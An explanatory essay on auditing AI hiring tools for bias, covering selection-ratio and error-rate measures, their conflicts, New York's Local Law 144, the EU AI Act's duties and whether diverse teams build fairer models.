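Luis doesn't say who should carry out the audits. She describes the fair use of AI as our responsibility as a society, and asks companies to follow the law and governments to provide clear guidance. She leaves open how to divide the work between the organisation that uses an AI system (the deployer) and the one that builds it (the provider). An employer that buys a program for ranking CVs can count whom it rejects, but it seldom sees the training data and usually can't change the model. The provider can change the model but may never learn who got the job, so an audit needs something from both. Complete transparency is difficult for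 the same reason, because an employer can't explain an algorithm that its supplier keeps secret.

Luis names only one technical standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which she correctly describes as a standard for managing information security. It includes assessing risks, protecting sensitive data and keeping intruders out. She adds that it requires organisations to audit their systems regularly, but those audits check for security weaknesses, so the fictional company whose tool rejected 80% of qualified women could hold a valid certificate. Luis doesn't claim otherwise, but she calls for audits against prejudice in the next paragraph without naming a standard for them, and a hurried reader could easily think one certificate covers both.

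### How a bias audit works

Luis doesn't describe an audit either. The following steps are common practice, applied to the version of the fictional hiring tool that uses data on career breaks but not on sex.

The auditor first chooses which groups to compare and on what outcome. Here the groups are men and women, and the outcome is whether the tool recommends them. The auditor needs to know each applicant's sex, even though it isn't one of the model's inputs. The choice of groups limits what the audit can find, so a comparison by sex won't show that a tool rejects most people over 50.

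Next, the auditor compares selection rates. The tool recommends 20% of the women and 95% of the men, so

selection ratio = 20% / 95% = 0.21

A rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool falls far short of that, and so did the managers it learned from, with a ratio of 0.5. The rule is unreliable for small groups. If a company picks five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8 and the company just passes, but with one woman fewer the ratio drops to 0.6. An auditor should therefore also calculate whether chance could explain the gap.

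The auditor then compares error rates. Everyone in the example is qualified, so every rejection is an error, and the tool rejects 80% of the women and 5% of the men.

To find the cause, the auditor can compare men and women who are alike in some respect, such as having taken a career break. The tool rejects all men and women with a career break and recommends all those without one, so the break accounts for the whole gap. Real models may use hundreds of pieces of information, and the auditor may have to submit altered copies of the same application to see which alteration changes the score.

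The company decides how to correct the tool. It could set a lower cut-off for women only, but US law has banned that for employment tests since 1991. It could remove the career break from the data. The tool would then recommend everyone and pass a second audit with a perfect ratio of 1, but it would no longer help the company choose whom to interview. Changing the tool's target to job performance would be better, if the company has reliable figures. Whichever correction it picks, the company should repeat the audit whenever the model or the applicants change.

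### When fairness measures conflict

Selection rates and error rates led to the same conclusion about the fictional tool because all the applicants were qualified. The two measures can conflict when some applicants are unqualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to drive a forklift, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the necessary licence. A tool that recommends exactly the licence holders makes no errors, but its selection ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule. To recommend 50 of each sex, it would have to reject 10 men with a licence and recommend 10 women without one.

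This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members whom the tool recommends, and f the share of its unqualified members whom it recommends. Then

selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

If the error rates are equal, t and f are the same for men and women, and subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

gap in selection rates = (q for men − q for women) × (t − f)

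For the forklift drivers, the gap is (0.6 − 0.4) × (1 − 0), or 20 percentage points. When the groups differ in q, the gap disappears only if t equals f, which means the tool, like a lottery, recommends unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

Which measure deserves more weight depends on how reliably "qualified" is judged. A forklift licence is easy to verify, but if "qualified" depends on marks given by prejudiced supervisors, equal error rates will hide the problem and unequal selection rates may expose it. A low ratio between selection rates is best treated as a reason to investigate. Similarly, under EU law, a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it objectively, as it could with the forklift licence.

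Luis doesn't choose between these measures. An employer could follow her advice, pick whichever measure its tool passes, and truthfully announce that it has audited the tool.

### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and post a notice with the job advertisement. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.21 and keep using the tool, though anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case.

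For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, because it may not use such a tool or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The published reports probably make the tools look better than they are, since employers with bad results have the strongest reason not to publish.

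*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working under the law, and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by the responsible city agency "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

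These findings are about compliance and enforcement. They don't show whether audited tools became fairer, so they count against a weakly enforced law more than against audits themselves. They do suggest that Luis's demand also needs a clear rule on which tools it covers and an authority to check compliance.

Spain has no comparable law, but the collaborative project IA+Igual analyses algorithms used in the country's labour market. In The Standard CIO's *¿Puede la Inteligencia Artificial superar el problema de los sesgos* (2025), Marisa Cruzado Collado acknowledges that AI's tendency to standardise can exclude people who need special attention. An audit of selection rates can easily miss this if, for example, only three of 500 applicants have a particular disability.

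### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and appraisal as high-risk, so they are legal but subject to extra duties. Several of these duties resemble what Luis asks for.

| Luis's demand | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Tell workers about the tools | Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them | Deployer |
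| Explain automated decisions | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly affects someone | Deployer |
| Train staff | Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Deployer |
| Audit for prejudice | Examine the data for possible bias, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it | Provider |
| Put dignity before efficiency | No direct equivalent | – |

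Unlike Luis, the Act thus divides the work. It requires less than complete transparency, but an explanation could still be useful. A woman rejected by the fictional company might learn that her career break counted against her, but not that the tool had rejected 80% of the qualified women, because finding that out requires comparing all the applicants.

The duty to examine data for bias is also weaker than an independent audit. Providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, and the Act sets no minimum selection ratio or maximum error rate. However, Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The fictional company would have had to write down that its records showed whom managers liked rather than who did the job well. The article also places special emphasis on systems whose results influence their own future input, as "high-potential"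 ratings can.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to employers and providers on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, according to the National Law Review. Most of the rules won't apply to tools already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Until that date, workers in Spain have to rely on other laws. Since 2021, one of these has required companies to tell works councils the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This partly meets Luis's first demand, though she doesn't mention it.

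The same amendment affects audits. Comparing results by ethnic origin or health requires data that the GDPR specially protects. The Act's original text let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias only in exceptional cases, when other data, such as artificial data, wouldn't work, and only with strict safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for this processing. Sex and age aren't on the GDPR's list of special categories, so the special protection is a poor excuse for a company that never checked its tool for bias against women or older applicants.

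Luis also asked governments for clear guidance, and Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has since published some. In a guide on data, AESIA (2025) explains Article 10 step by step, with annexes on sources of bias and ways to measure and treat it. The guide isn't binding, and the agency planned to revise it after the amendment. A European standard on managing bias, which the guide lists as still in preparation, would be closer to what Luis wants from an audit than ISO/IEC 27001.

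Two of the guide's three running examples, a system for deciding promotions and a biometric time clock, come from the workplace.

AESIA says Article 10 is mainly for providers. A deployer must apply the same measures if it takes part in development or is responsible for the training or test data, as the fictional company was. Another article requires deployers who control the data they feed into a system to make sure those data are relevant, and AESIA concludes that such deployers must also take the same measures as the provider. That seems to go too far, because an employer that uploads CVs can check that they are complete and belong to the right vacancy, but it can't examine training data it has never seen.

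### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

Luis doesn't recommend more diverse development teams as a remedy for bias in the 2024 article or in her 2023 answers to Sales, although other writers on AI bias often do and she campaigns for women in technology. She comes closest in her column for *UNO*, where she says that the leaders of the future create with a diverse and global public in mind, and that recognising new leaders will help to end gender inequality. The first point is about customers and the second is about careers, so neither addresses bias in models.

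Others, such as Souto-Romero in the journal *Investigaciones Feministas*, do recommend bringing more women into the AI industry to avoid gender bias in development teams. The teaching material *Cuidado con la brecha* (2025) says that most AI teams are made up of men and that their design choices reflect their blind spots.

The engineer Pamela Scheurer, co-founder of the data analysis company Nubimetrics, disagrees. She told the Argentine newspaper El Cronista that it doesn't matter whether the people who program an algorithm are men, women or transgender, because if there is discrimination today, AI will reproduce it. She did say that women had contributed a great deal to her own team. In the same article, the software architect María Paula Prado Ramírez argued that models become more inclusive when women take part in the studies that precede them.

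An experiment by the economist Bo Cowgill and colleagues, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), largely supports Scheurer. About 400 AI engineers each built a model to predict people's maths scores. The researchers randomly varied the conditions, for example by giving some engineers better training data and reminding others about bias. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data, and the researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code.

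They also found a real advantage of diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. If two models have errors of the same typical size that average out to zero, and r is the correlation between them, then

squared error of the averaged prediction = (1 + r) / 2 × squared error of one model

In an invented example, averaging the models leaves 90% of the squared error when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but only 60% when the correlation is 0.2. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as a prejudice in their common training data.

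The engineers in the experiment worked alone, and the researchers had already decided what the models should predict. Prado Ramírez was talking about an earlier stage, when a team can still change that decision. At the fictional company, someone who had taken a career break might have asked why career breaks were in the data, or why the model was learning to imitate the managers.
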